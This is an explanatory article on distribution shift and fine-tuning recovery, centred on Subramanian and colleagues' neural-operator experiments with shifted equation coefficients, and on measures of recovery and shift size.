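# How fine-tuning recovers performance lost under distribution shift

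## What is being measured

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a machine-learning model's training data and the data people later apply it to. A model that learned to find tumours in tissue slides from a few hospitals will usually make more mistakes on slides from another hospital, where the equipment and the patients differ. A common remedy is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on a small number of examples from the new setting. In many experiments, a few examples recover much of the lost accuracy, each further example helps less than the one before, and recovery takes longer when the new data differ more from the old. How far that pattern holds depends a good deal on what researchers measure, and they sometimes use the same name for different measurements.

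### Pre-training, fine-tuning and the control

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples with known answers, computes the error, and changes the weights slightly to reduce it. Pre-training does this on a large body of data. The source distribution is how often different inputs and answers occur in that data. The target distribution is the shifted distribution on which someone then wants to use the model.

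Zero-shot transfer applies the pre-trained model to the target without changing its weights. Few-shot fine-tuning continues training the pre-trained weights on a small number, n, of target examples. There is no agreed size for "few". *Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning* (Subramanian, Bhimji and colleagues, 2023), a study of networks that solve physics equations, uses the term for around ten examples. The "low-shot" image experiments in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023) use from about a thousand images to tens of thousands. Few-shot prompting, despite its similar name, is a different procedure that places the examples in a language model's input and leaves the weights unchanged.

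Fine-tuning also requires choosing which weights to change. Many networks consist of a feature extractor with weights B, which turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x) called features, and a final linear layer or "head" v, which outputs a weighted sum of those features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) defines full fine-tuning as updating B and v together, with B starting at its pre-trained value, and linear probing as keeping B fixed at that value and fitting only v.

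A low error after fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that pre-training helped, since the target examples might have been enough on their own. To check, researchers train the same network on the same target examples from random weights, which is called a from-scratch control. The comparison is fair only if the control trains for long enough. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a network that predicts airflow around airfoils (wing cross-sections). They trained the controls for 300 passes through the data and the fine-tuned models for 150, because networks converge more slowly from random weights.

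Sometimes a fine-tuned model performs worse than the control trained from scratch, which is known as negative transfer. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) reports a case with MORPH, a model pre-trained mostly on fluid simulations. On simulations of fracturing tungsten, the fine-tuned MORPH had a higher error than the same architecture trained from scratch on equal amounts of data.

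### Kinds of shift

Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs and P(y|x) the distribution of answers given an input. In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons, which look different but are labeled the same way. In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input has a different right answer. This happens with one of the two targets in the airflow study, which adds a model of where smooth flow turns turbulent and so changes the solution for the same airfoil at the same speed and angle. *Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) uses this narrow definition but notes that other authors apply "concept shift" to any distribution shift.

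Covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. One existing measure of concept shift takes the source's labelling rule f_S and the target's rule f_T, and averages the disagreement |f_S(x) − f_T(x)| over inputs from one of the two distributions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this measure fails when source and target inputs do not overlap. Where the source has no inputs, f_S is undetermined, so the average can take almost any value. For example, photographs don't determine how cartoons should be labelled, so we can't use them to test whether the labelling rule stayed the same. Chen and Xia instead pair source inputs with target inputs, mostly close neighbours, and compare the labels across each pair. The problem is smaller in physics, where a known equation determines the answer for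 inputs well outside the training data.

Shifts can also be either controlled or natural. In a controlled shift, the experimenter changes one known factor by a known amount, as Subramanian and colleagues did with a coefficient in an equation. A natural shift comes with the data, such as when images come from a new hospital or a new camera. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) contains ten datasets with natural shifts, including wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps and tissue slides from five hospitals. A new camera trap can change the background, the light and the mix of species at once, and there is no obvious scale for measuring the size of that change. Plotting recovery against the size of the shift therefore more or less requires a controlled shift.

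Results from synthetic shifts may not apply to natural ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise or blur, often carried over little or not at all to natural changes. They did not fine-tune the models on the shifted images, so this isn't direct evidence that recovery differs between the two kinds of shift. But it does seem like a reason not to assume that a recovery curve from a controlled experiment will hold for a natural shift, such as data from a new hospital.

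### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution performance"

Suppose researchers pre-train a model on distribution A, fine-tune it on a few examples from B, and test it on new data from B and on data from C, which they did not use in fine-tuning. Which result measures out-of-distribution performance?

Subramanian and colleagues, Rautela and colleagues, and others who study transfer in physics models measure out-of-distribution performance as the error on B after fine-tuning, because B lies outside the pre-training data. Kumar and colleagues and Singh and colleagues measure it as the error on C, because C lies outside the fine-tuning data. They call the error on B *in-distribution* performance.

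The second group is explicit about its setup. Singh and colleagues say they use out-of-distribution data only for evaluation, in contrast to cross-domain few-shot learning, where the fine-tuning examples come from the new domain. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pre-training data includes inputs from both B and C, so C need not be new to the pre-trained model. In one of their examples, an image network is pre-trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a smaller one. It correctly classifies 98% of new CIFAR-10 images but only 82% of images from another collection, STL.

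Chen and Xia use two older terms that depend on access to target data: domain adaptation when those data are available, and domain generalization when they are not. The simplest approach is to call B the target distribution and C an unseen distribution, and to state which one each result concerns. Performance on the two can move in opposite directions. Kumar and colleagues found that, on average, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the target distribution but lost to it on unseen distributions. They attribute the loss to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the fine-tuning examples and leaves the features of other inputs mismatched with the new head.

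### Measures of recovery

Let Eₙ be the error on the target after fine-tuning on n target examples, so E₀ is the zero-shot error. The recovery curve plots Eₙ against n. The table below gives invented errors for two targets, one near the source distribution and one far from it, along with the errors of the from-scratch control for each. At n = 0 the control is a network with random weights.

| Target examples, n | Near target, fine-tuned | Near target, from scratch | Far target, fine-tuned | Far target, from scratch |
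|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The recovered fraction is the share of the initial gap that fine-tuning has closed:

(E₀ − Eₙ) / (E₀ − Eref)

Eref is the error that ample target data would give. If the reference is the fine-tuned model's error at 10,000 examples, the recovered fraction on the near target at n = 100 is (0.20 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that fine-tuning has not helped, 1 means that it has closed the whole gap, and a negative value means that it has increased the error. The recovered fraction depends on the choice of reference. On the far target at n = 100, it is (0.84 − 0.12) / (0.84 − 0.04) = 0.90, but it would be 1.00 for the same fine-tuned model if the reference were the control's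 error at 10,000 examples (0.12).

The sample-efficiency gain is m divided by n, where m is the number of examples the control needs to match the fine-tuned model's error at n examples. On the near target, the fine-tuned error at n = 100 is 0.08. The control's error is 0.16 at 1,000 examples and 0.04 at 10,000, so it reaches 0.08 somewhere in between. In such cases, Pochinapeddi and colleagues estimate m by drawing a straight line between the two measured points with both axes on a logarithmic scale. Since 0.08 is halfway between 0.16 and 0.04 on that scale, m is halfway between 1,000 and 10,000, or about 3,160, and the gain is about 32.

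The gain therefore depends somewhat on how one interpolates the curve. For one target in the airflow study, three ways of interpolating the same measurements give gains of 2.8, 3.3 and 4.8. Sometimes the measurements don't extend far enough to find m. In the invented table, the fine-tuned error on the far target is 0.08 at n = 1,000, while the control's error is still 0.12 after 10,000 examples, so we know only that the gain is more than 10.

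Other authors compare the curves at equal n instead. The "transfer gain" of Rautela and colleagues is the control's error divided by the fine-tuned model's error at a fixed number of examples. On the near target at n = 100, that is 0.32 / 0.08 = 4, which describes the same advantage as the 32 above. In the airflow study at 1,000 examples, the ratio of errors for predicted lift was 1.40 and the ratio of examples was 3.25. The peak gain of about 2 that Rautela and colleagues report therefore does not show that pre-training helped less than in a study with a sample-efficiency gain of 3.

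### Four meanings of "slower recovery"

Subramanian and colleagues write in a figure caption that recovery through fine-tuning "is slower" as the shift increases, but the caption gives no formula for "slower". The word could mean at least four things, and the conclusion a reader draws from the invented table depends on which meaning they choose.

| Meaning of "slower" | Near target | Far target | Which recovers more slowly? |
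|---|---|---|---|
| Higher error at the same n (n = 100) | 0.08 | 0.12 | Far |
| More examples to reach a fixed error (0.08) | 100 | 1,000 | Far |
| Lower recovered fraction at the same n (n = 100) | 75% | 90% | Near |
| Smaller advantage over the from-scratch control (sample-efficiency gain at n = 100) | 32 | 100 | Near |

Two targets can be compared by their error after the same number of fine-tuning examples, or by how many examples each needs to reach a fixed error. Both measures rank the targets the same way unless the recovery curves cross, but one can make the difference look much larger than the other does. Here the far target has 1.5 times the error of the near target but needs ten times as many examples.

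The recovered fraction is higher for the far target because that target had much more error to recover from. Its error fell from 0.84 to 0.12, but still ended above the near target's. A researcher who reports only this measure could find that recovery gets faster with larger shifts, because zero-shot error grows more than the error that remains after fine-tuning.

The sample-efficiency gain also favours the far target because that target is hard for the control to learn. This is arguably a strength of the measure. A large shift may produce a problem that is harder for any network to learn, and raw error doesn't separate that difficulty from the usefulness of the pre-trained weights. But a gain of 100 can still leave the error too high for any practical use.

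Similar reversals occur in real data. Pochinapeddi and colleagues used two targets, one with new airfoil shapes and one with both new shapes and a change in the modelled physics. Before fine-tuning, the error in predicted lift was larger on the shapes-only target (0.50 versus 0.33), but lift itself was also larger there. As a share of each target's average lift, the error was smaller on the shapes-only target (0.88 versus 0.94). The order of the sample-efficiency gains also depended on the amount of target data. With 1,000 target examples, the gain was larger on the shapes-only target (3.25 versus 2.58), but with 5,000 it was smaller (1.56 versus 1.86).

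## The experiment that pushed an equation's coefficients out of range

The claim that recovery slows as the shift grows comes from a 2023 experiment with physics equations. Subramanian and colleagues trained neural networks to solve an equation with coefficients from one range, then tested and fine-tuned them on coefficients from increasingly distant ranges. The result is much easier to interpret than one from hospital images because a single number sets the size of the shift and a formula gives the exact solution at any value of that number. The main complication is that the equation probably also becomes harder to learn as the number grows.

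### Solving equations with a neural network

Picture a thin plate with heat entering at some points and leaving at others. After a while the temperature stops changing. The Poisson equation describes this final state:

−div(K∇u) = f

Here f is the heat that enters or leaves at each point, u is the temperature, and K describes how readily heat flows in each direction. ∇u is the slope of the temperature, and div gives the net flow out of a point. In anisotropic materials, heat flows more easily in some directions than in others, as it does along the grain of wood. In the experiment, K has two main directions at right angles. Heat flows with strength 1 along the first and e along the second, so e is an eigenvalue of K. At e = 1 heat flows equally in all directions, and at e = 10 it flows ten times as readily along the second direction as along the first. The value of e sets the size of the shift.

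The second equation adds a steady current with velocity v, which carries the heat along:

−div(K∇u) + v·∇u = f

Advection carries heat with the current, and diffusion spreads it through the material. The ratio Ψ = ‖v·∇u‖ / ‖div(K∇u)‖ is the size of the advection term divided by that of the diffusion term, so a larger Ψ means stronger advection relative to diffusion.

A conventional solver computes u from scratch for each new f and K. A neural operator is a network that takes functions as input, here f and K, and outputs another function, here u. It learns from examples solved by a conventional solver, then predicts u for new inputs. Each function is stored as a grid of 128 by 128 values, so the task resembles turning one image into another.

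The experiment used a Fourier neural operator, a design that Li, Kovachki and colleagues introduced in *Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (2020). The Fourier transform rewrites a function as a sum of waves with different frequencies and directions. Each layer of the network does the following:

1. It transforms its input into waves.
2. It multiplies the low-frequency waves by learned weights and drops the rest.
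3. It transforms the result back into a grid.
4. It adds a separate linear function of the layer's input at each point, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function.

Each wave extends across the whole plate, so a single layer can relate distant points. The review *Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Neural Operators for Parametric PDEs* (2025) explains that an ordinary convolutional layer combines only nearby points, so a network needs many of them to cover the same distance.

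This design suits the Poisson equation unusually well, because the exact solution also works wave by wave. For a wave in f with frequencies kₓ and k_y, the amplitude of the same wave in u is

û = f̂ / (K₁₁kₓ² + 2K₁₂kₓk_y + K₂₂k_y²)

where f̂ is the wave's amplitude in f, and K₁₁, K₁₂ and K₂₂ are the entries of K. Subramanian and colleagues used this formula to generate the correct answers for training and testing. If K never changed, a network would only need to learn one multiplier for each wave. Since K does change, it has to learn how all the multipliers depend on K, and a shift in e tests whether what it learned holds outside the range it trained on.

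### The design

For the Poisson equation, the source distribution had e spread evenly between 1 and 5, and the two main directions of K were rotated by a random angle. Each f was a sum of narrow bumps with random heights, with 20% to 80% of the bumps missing. Varying f and K together matters because a network trained on a fixed f might fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to e. The pre-training set had 32,768 (2¹⁵) examples.

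The targets kept the same equation and took coefficients from other ranges:

| Label | Poisson, range of e | Advection–diffusion, range of Ψ | Position relative to the source range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 to 5 | 0.2 to 1 | – |
| No shift | 1 to 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Inside |
| Mild | 2.5 to 7.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 | Partly inside |
| Medium | 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 | Next to it, no overlap |
| Large | 10 to 20 | 2 to 5 | Beyond a gap |

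The mild range for the second equation in the paper's table is almost certainly a copying error. The table lists 0.2 to 0.4 for both "none" and "mild", and Subramanian and colleagues repeated the row in the final conference version. But the appendix plots the mild case with a range of 0.4 to 1.6, which partly overlaps the source range, as the mild Poisson range does.

The labels describe how the ranges overlap and don't come from a calculated distance. Even "no shift" is slightly loose, because that target covers only the lower part of the source range, though it contains no coefficients outside that range. All of these are covariate shifts because K is one of the network's inputs and the same equation links inputs to answers throughout.

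Multiplying both f and K by ten leaves u unchanged, but a network that receives the raw numbers would have to learn this from examples. Input sizes also varied by a factor of up to 100. Subramanian and colleagues therefore rescaled each example by the size of its own f, so that equivalent pairs of f and K produce identical inputs. They found that performance could be quite poor without this step. The rescaling divides every entry of K by the same number, so it preserves e, the ratio between K's two directions, and the shift remains present in the inputs.

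For each number of target examples, they fine-tuned the pre-trained network and trained a control from scratch. They tried five learning rates (the size of each change to the weights) for every combination of network size and number of examples. The best learning rate was much smaller when there were few examples, because larger steps risked overfitting. They measured error as the size of the difference between the predicted and true solutions divided by the size of the true solution, so an error of 0.01 means about 1%.

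The errors at small n are probably lower than they would be in practice, because the researchers had a further 4,096 solved examples for each problem, which they used to choose the learning rate and to pick the best version of the network during training. Someone with only 64 solved examples in total could not tune so carefully. The from-scratch control also used these validation examples, so they affect the absolute errors more than the comparison with fine-tuning.

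### Results on the Poisson equation

With no shift, the pre-trained network was already very accurate, and fine-tuning did not change its error at any number of examples. No performance had been lost, so the recovered fraction is meaningless for this target. The control network, trained from scratch, did far worse until it had a large amount of data.

Under the mild shift, zero-shot error rose but stayed well below the control's. Fine-tuning on a few target examples reduced it, and adding more helped further until returns diminished.

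The medium shift increased the zero-shot error again, and the network needed more fine-tuning examples to get back to a good result. Subramanian and colleagues call zero-shot performance on this target "excellent" in one place and say it suffers in another. Both descriptions fit, because the error was low compared with the control's but high compared with the error on closer targets.

Under the large shift, the pre-trained network performed poorly both zero-shot and after fine-tuning on a few examples. Pre-training still helped, since the fine-tuned network beat the control, but its errors remained relatively high.

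For the medium shift, the fine-tuned network needed about 64 target examples to reach an error of 0.01, while the control needed about 8,000, more than 100 times as many. The researchers repeated this experiment five times with different random seeds and found little variation, though somewhat more for the control. They don't report such repeats for the other shifts.

The saving looks smaller once we include the 32,768 solved examples from the source used for pre-training. For a single target, training from scratch takes 8,000 examples, far fewer than the 32,768 for pre-training plus 64 for fine-tuning. If every target were like this one, pre-training would reduce the total number of solved examples only from about the fifth target onward. This matters to a laboratory that has to generate all the data itself, but not to someone who downloads a pre-trained network.

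The advantage also shrinks as target data accumulate. Near 2¹⁵ target examples, the control has as much target data as the pre-trained network had source data, and the two reach similar errors. Subramanian and colleagues say that fine-tuning remained ahead at every scale, so a small lead may persist, but by then pre-training has little practical value for this target.

Network size also affected the results. The researchers compared networks with roughly 64,000, 1 million, 16 million and 256 million weights on the medium shift. The smallest network's error never fell below 0.01, whether it started from pre-trained or random weights and however many target examples it had. Larger networks did better in both cases, and increasing the size helped more with fine-tuning. The 256-million-weight network had the lowest errors.

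Part of this effect may come from the number of frequencies each network kept rather than its number of weights. The smallest network kept four frequencies along each axis, while the two largest kept 32. The bumps in f are about 1/32 as wide as the plate, so a network restricted to four frequencies loses much of their detail in its Fourier layers, and no amount of pre-training would fully make up for that. But errors also fell between the networks with 16 million and 256 million weights, which differed only in the width of their layers.

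### A second equation and a mixture of three

The results for advection–diffusion were similar. Zero-shot error was low inside the source range and grew as Ψ moved away from it, and fine-tuning brought the error back down. According to the appendix, recovery is slower for large shifts in the sense that more examples are needed to reach a desired error.

Subramanian and colleagues also pre-trained one network on a mixture of three equations. The third was the Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves and whose solutions can oscillate rapidly. The network received the coefficients of all three equations as inputs, with zeros for any terms an equation lacks. When they fine-tuned it on each equation in turn, it kept its large advantage over networks trained from scratch.

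However, the network pre-trained on the mixture still made noticeably larger errors when the Helmholtz coefficient shifted. This coefficient, the wavenumber, controls how fast the solution oscillates, and it ranged from 1 to 10 in the source data and from 2 to 12 in the target data. A network pre-trained on Helmholtz data alone performed about equally well on this target, so examples from other equations seem to have done little to prepare the network for unfamiliar values of the coefficient.

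### Shift or difficulty?

Recovery could be slower on the Poisson targets farther from the source range because of the distance or because those targets are harder to learn. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the system with large anisotropy "is also harder to emulate" and might need more data in general. If so, a network would need more examples at e = 20 than at e = 2 even if it were trained from scratch.

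The exact solution suggests one reason why. Take a wave whose direction makes an angle φ with the direction of weakest heat flow. The formula divides its amplitude by

|k|² × (1 + (e − 1) sin²φ)

where |k| is the wave's overall frequency. At e = 5, the wave has to turn by 30° before this divisor doubles. At e = 20, a turn of about 13° is enough. The correct answer therefore depends more sharply on direction when e is large, and a network presumably needs more examples to learn a sharper dependence.

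Every shift in the experiment also goes the same way, toward larger e or larger Ψ. Anisotropy is lowest in the target with no shift and highest in the target with the largest shift. No target outside the source range is easier than the source. Shift and difficulty are therefore confounded, and we can't tell from the recovery curves alone how much each contributes.

The from-scratch controls partly separate a target's difficulty from its distance from the source distribution. A control has no source distribution, so if it does worse on a distant target, the target itself must be harder. With the Helmholtz equation, moving even moderately out of range clearly hurt both the fine-tuned network and the control, so difficulty does seem to explain some of the fine-tuned network's loss, at least for that equation.

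If difficulty were the only factor, we might expect pre-training to help about as much on a distant target as on a near one. We can check this roughly using the appendix, where Subramanian and colleagues estimated how many examples the control would need to match each fine-tuned network's error. The estimates were in the thousands to tens of thousands for nearly all the shifts in both equations. The exception was the large Poisson shift, where the advantage was smaller, though still substantial, with zero or few target examples.

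This exception is the study's best evidence that distance itself matters. The pre-trained weights helped less on that target, compared with a control given the same difficult equation. The plots may understate the contrast because they omit the cases where pre-training helped most, those in which the fine-tuned network beat the best control.

I wouldn't put much weight on one exception, though.

It concerns a single target, with no reported repeats, and difficulty may not affect a fine-tuned network and a control equally. The advection–diffusion results also suggest the opposite. The fine-tuned network needed more examples as the shift grew, but its advantage over the control stayed in the thousands of examples or more. Difficulty could explain a good part of that increase, although a range as wide as "thousands to tens of thousands" could hide a sizeable change in the advantage.

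A cleaner test would hold the target fixed and vary the source. For example, researchers could pre-train one network on e from 1 to 5 and another on e from 5 to 10, then fine-tune both on e from 10 to 20. The target would be equally hard for both, so any difference in recovery would have to come from the pre-training. Researchers could also pre-train at high anisotropy and fine-tune at low anisotropy, where slow recovery would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of the target. The 2023 study includes neither test.

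Measuring difficulty separately would also help. *Pre-Generating Multi-Difficulty PDE Data for Few-Shot Neural PDE Solvers* (Choudhary, Singh and colleagues, 2025) ranks fluid-flow problems by how long a conventional solver takes on them, which doesn't depend on any network. That measure would not separate the Poisson targets, because the exact formula takes the same time at e = 2 as at e = 20. The paper's hardest flows also lie well outside the range of its easy ones, so the same confound would affect a network moved from easy flows to hard ones.

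### How far the result extends

Subramanian and colleagues say their main limitation is that they relied on one architecture, the Fourier neural operator. This may matter more than usual here, because the network has much the same structure as the exact solution. All the problems have periodic boundaries, so whatever leaves one edge of the plate re-enters at the opposite edge, which also suits a network built from waves. A network without these advantages might lose more accuracy outside the source range, or need more examples to recover it.

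A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Data-Efficient Operator Learning via Unsupervised Pretraining and In-Context Learning* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2024), used both a Fourier neural operator and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It included the Poisson and Helmholtz equations, but the researchers pre-trained on inputs without solutions, by having the network reconstruct hidden or blurred parts of the input. The study therefore doesn't show whether a transformer would have the same recovery curves after the original kind of pre-training.

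The problems are also simple by the standards of physics. They are two-dimensional, and the training answers contain no measurement noise. They are also steady, so errors can't build up over time as they can in a weather forecast. Subramanian and colleagues add that shifts in physics differ in kind from those in images or text. A new coefficient can give the solution fine detail at frequencies that hardly appeared before, whereas a typical image shift changes something like the colours or the context. In Berkeley Lab's *The M.O. of ML*, an article about the study, co-author Amir Gholaminejad stressed that much about how these models generalize remained unexplored. Later physics studies have tried other networks, as well as shifts that no single coefficient can describe, such as new shapes and materials.

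## Why zero-shot error grows with the shift

The pre-trained Poisson network got worse as e rose above 5 because training had corrected its errors only for e between 1 and 5. Beyond that range, its output depended on how the architecture extrapolated the learned function, and extrapolation usually drifts away from the true answer.

### Past the edge of the training data

Many different settings of a network's weights give nearly the same outputs on the training examples but very different outputs elsewhere. Because these settings fit the examples about equally well, the one that training reaches depends on the architecture, the random starting weights and the training procedure.

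Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks on the function x² for x between −3 and 3, then tested them between −6 and 6. One network used ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. A network of such units can only draw straight segments. It approximates the curve with many short ones, and past its last breakpoint it extends the final segment forever. The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so from there on the network predicts roughly 6x − 9. The error is then

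x² − (6x − 9) = (x − 3)²

or the square of the distance from the training range. It is 1 at x = 4, 9 at x = 6 and 49 at x = 10.

Networks with other units failed differently. Sigmoid units level off at extreme inputs, so that network's predictions flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other while x² kept growing. The network with GELU units, which are standard in language models, stayed closest to the curve between −6 and 6, but farther out its predictions also followed a straight line. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, and the right answer is 40,000. All three networks fit the training range almost exactly, so their errors there didn't show how differently they would behave outside it.

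Distance from the training data does not increase error if the architecture continues the function correctly. A ReLU network trained on |x| extrapolates with almost no error because |x| consists of two straight lines. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that, outside the training range, two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, and finds that they extrapolate linear functions well. The training data must also include every bend in the function. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A ReLU network could represent it exactly, but after training on three teeth it would not produce the other forty-seven.

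A rough calculation for the Poisson equation shows how a network can be nearly right just outside its training range and useless at four times the range's upper limit. For a wave along the direction of strongest heat flow, the divisor in the exact solution is proportional to e, so the network has to learn the curve 1/e. Suppose it learned the curve perfectly up to e = 5 and then continued in a straight line. Its multiplier would be 25% too small at e = 7.5, zero at e = 10, and −0.4 at e = 20, where the right value is 0.05. These figures are only an illustration, because the real network has several layers and need not continue in a straight line.

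Error doesn't always grow without limit. Rocha and colleagues discuss experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions moved toward a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. This tends to happen when inputs have many dimensions and the network normalizes its internal values or outputs probabilities, which can't exceed 1. The error would then level off once the predictions stopped depending on the input.

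### What the error bounds guarantee

Learning theory offers a more general link between shift and error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a widely used result for models that give yes-or-no answers:

ε_T ≤ ε_S + d₁ + min(E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T|)

Here ε_S and ε_T are the model's error rates on the source and the target. The second term, d₁, measures how much the two input distributions differ. The last term is the average disagreement between the labelling rules f_S and f_T, taken over source inputs or target inputs, whichever average is smaller.

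The argument goes from source error to target error in two steps:

1. Keep the source inputs, but mark the model's answers by the target's rule. The error can rise by at most the share of source inputs on which the two rules disagree.
2. Keep the target's rule, but replace the source inputs with target inputs. The error on any one input lies between 0 and 1, so the average can rise by at most the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

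Taking the steps in the opposite order gives the disagreement over target inputs instead, so the theorem's bound holds with the smaller of the two disagreements.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Ben-David and colleagues define d₁ as twice this distance, so the theorem allows for more error than the second step requires.

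Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, state a version for language models and for any loss between 0 and a maximum B. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2B × TV + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

R_test is the expected loss on the target, R̂_train is the average loss on n training examples, and TV is the total variation distance. Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between distributions of whole input–answer pairs, so a change in the labelling rule already counts toward it and needs no separate term. The last term allows for luck in drawing the training sample. It is the usual term for a model chosen before anyone draws the sample. A network trained on that sample could have a loss near zero because it memorized it, so it seems safer to read R̂_train as the loss on source examples that the network did not train on.

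Ben-David and colleagues give two objections to their own first bound. Nobody can estimate d₁ accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions. It also counts every difference between the distributions, including ones that could never affect the model's errors. Their second theorem replaces d₁ with a narrower measure, which considers only sets of inputs on which two models of the chosen type could disagree:

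ε_T ≤ ε_S + ½d_HΔH + λ

λ is the combined source and target error of the single model that does best on both together. If λ is large, no model of that type handles both distributions, and low source error is no reason to expect low target error. Ben-David and colleagues show that one can estimate a closely related divergence by training a classifier to tell unlabelled source inputs from unlabelled target inputs. The more easily it succeeds, the larger the divergence.

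All these results are upper bounds on the error, so they don't prove that error must rise with the shift, since a bound can rise while the error stays the same. For example, a network that has learned |x| stays accurate on a target that has no overlap with the source, even though the bounds allow for complete failure there.

### Three ways to measure the same four shifts

The Poisson targets differ only in the range of e, so they allow a direct comparison between measures of shift. The figures below are new calculations from the ranges Subramanian and colleagues used, with the source spread evenly from 1 to 5.

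| Target range of e | Label in the study | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Mean distance to the source range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.5 | None | 0.625 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | Mild | 0.5 | 2 | 0.625 |
| 5 to 10 | Medium | 1 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 to 20 | Large | 1 | 12 | 10 |

Total variation ranks the targets in the wrong order. The source and the mild target share half their probability, so the distance between them is 0.5. The target from 1 to 2.5 lies inside the source range but covers only a small part of it, so its distance is larger, 0.625. Yet the network lost some accuracy on the mild target and none on the target from 1 to 2.5. Total variation also doesn't distinguish the medium shift from the large one, because neither target overlaps the source except at the single point e = 5, and both get the maximum value.

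The bounds are therefore uninformative here. In Zhao and colleagues' version, the shift term for the four targets is 1.25B, B, 2B and 2B, but the loss can't exceed B. The narrower measure from the second theorem wouldn't separate the medium and large shifts either, if two models of the chosen type can disagree exactly when e is above 5.

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It ranks the four targets in the observed order because it accounts for how far apart the ranges are. But it gives the harmless target a distance of 1.25, more than half the mild target's distance.

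The last column averages the distance from each target value of e to the nearest value in the source range, counting values inside the range as zero. For the mild target, half the values lie above 5, by 1.25 on average, which gives 0.625. This measure puts the targets in the observed order and is zero where the network lost nothing. It also depends on the direction of the shift. For a network trained on e from 1 to 5 and tested on 1 to 2.5, the mean distance is 0. Swapping the two ranges would raise it to 0.78, because most target values would then lie outside the source range, while total variation and Wasserstein distance would stay at 0.625 and 1.25.

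So a useful measure of shift should be directed, capturing how far the target lies outside the source, and should keep growing after the two stop overlapping. But four targets are weak evidence for any particular formula, especially since the more distant targets are probably also harder. Computing the mean distance also requires a known quantity such as e, which is rarely available for natural shifts.

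The first failure of total variation also occurs in real data. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, describes total variation as an unsigned measure of difference. In its experiments on predicting income and hospital readmission, distributions changed without hurting accuracy, so an alarm that responds to any difference would raise false alarms.

### Accuracy on the line

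For natural shifts, a model's source accuracy often predicts its target accuracy better than any measured distance between the two distributions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. For each shift, they plotted every model's source accuracy against its target accuracy, on a scale that stretches out the values near 0% and 100%. The points often fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and tested on a re-creation of that dataset, the line explained 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Models with different architectures, lengths of training or numbers of training examples fell at different points along the same line.

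The bounds don't predict this pattern. They restrict target accuracy to a narrow range only when it has to be almost equal to source accuracy, but Miller and colleagues found target accuracy that was predictable and clearly lower than source accuracy.

They offer a simple model of why zero-shot error grows with the shift. Two classes of inputs form two round clouds of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds' centres by α and their spread by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. On the probit scale, a linear classifier's target accuracy is then close to α/γ times its source accuracy, so a smaller ratio means a larger loss. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the source would get about 87.5% on the target, and one with 99% would get about 94.8%. When inputs have many dimensions, the random push hardly affects accuracy because it is unlikely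 to line up with the direction the classifier uses, although total variation would count it in full.

Miller and colleagues' line also compares different models under one shift, whereas Subramanian and colleagues' Poisson experiment compared different shifts for one model. The line can be used to predict which of two models will probably do better at a new hospital. Predicting how much accuracy either will lose there requires first estimating the line for that hospital, which normally takes labelled examples. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, for some shifts, how often pairs of models agree with each other also follows a line, which can be used to estimate the loss without labels because measuring agreement requires none.

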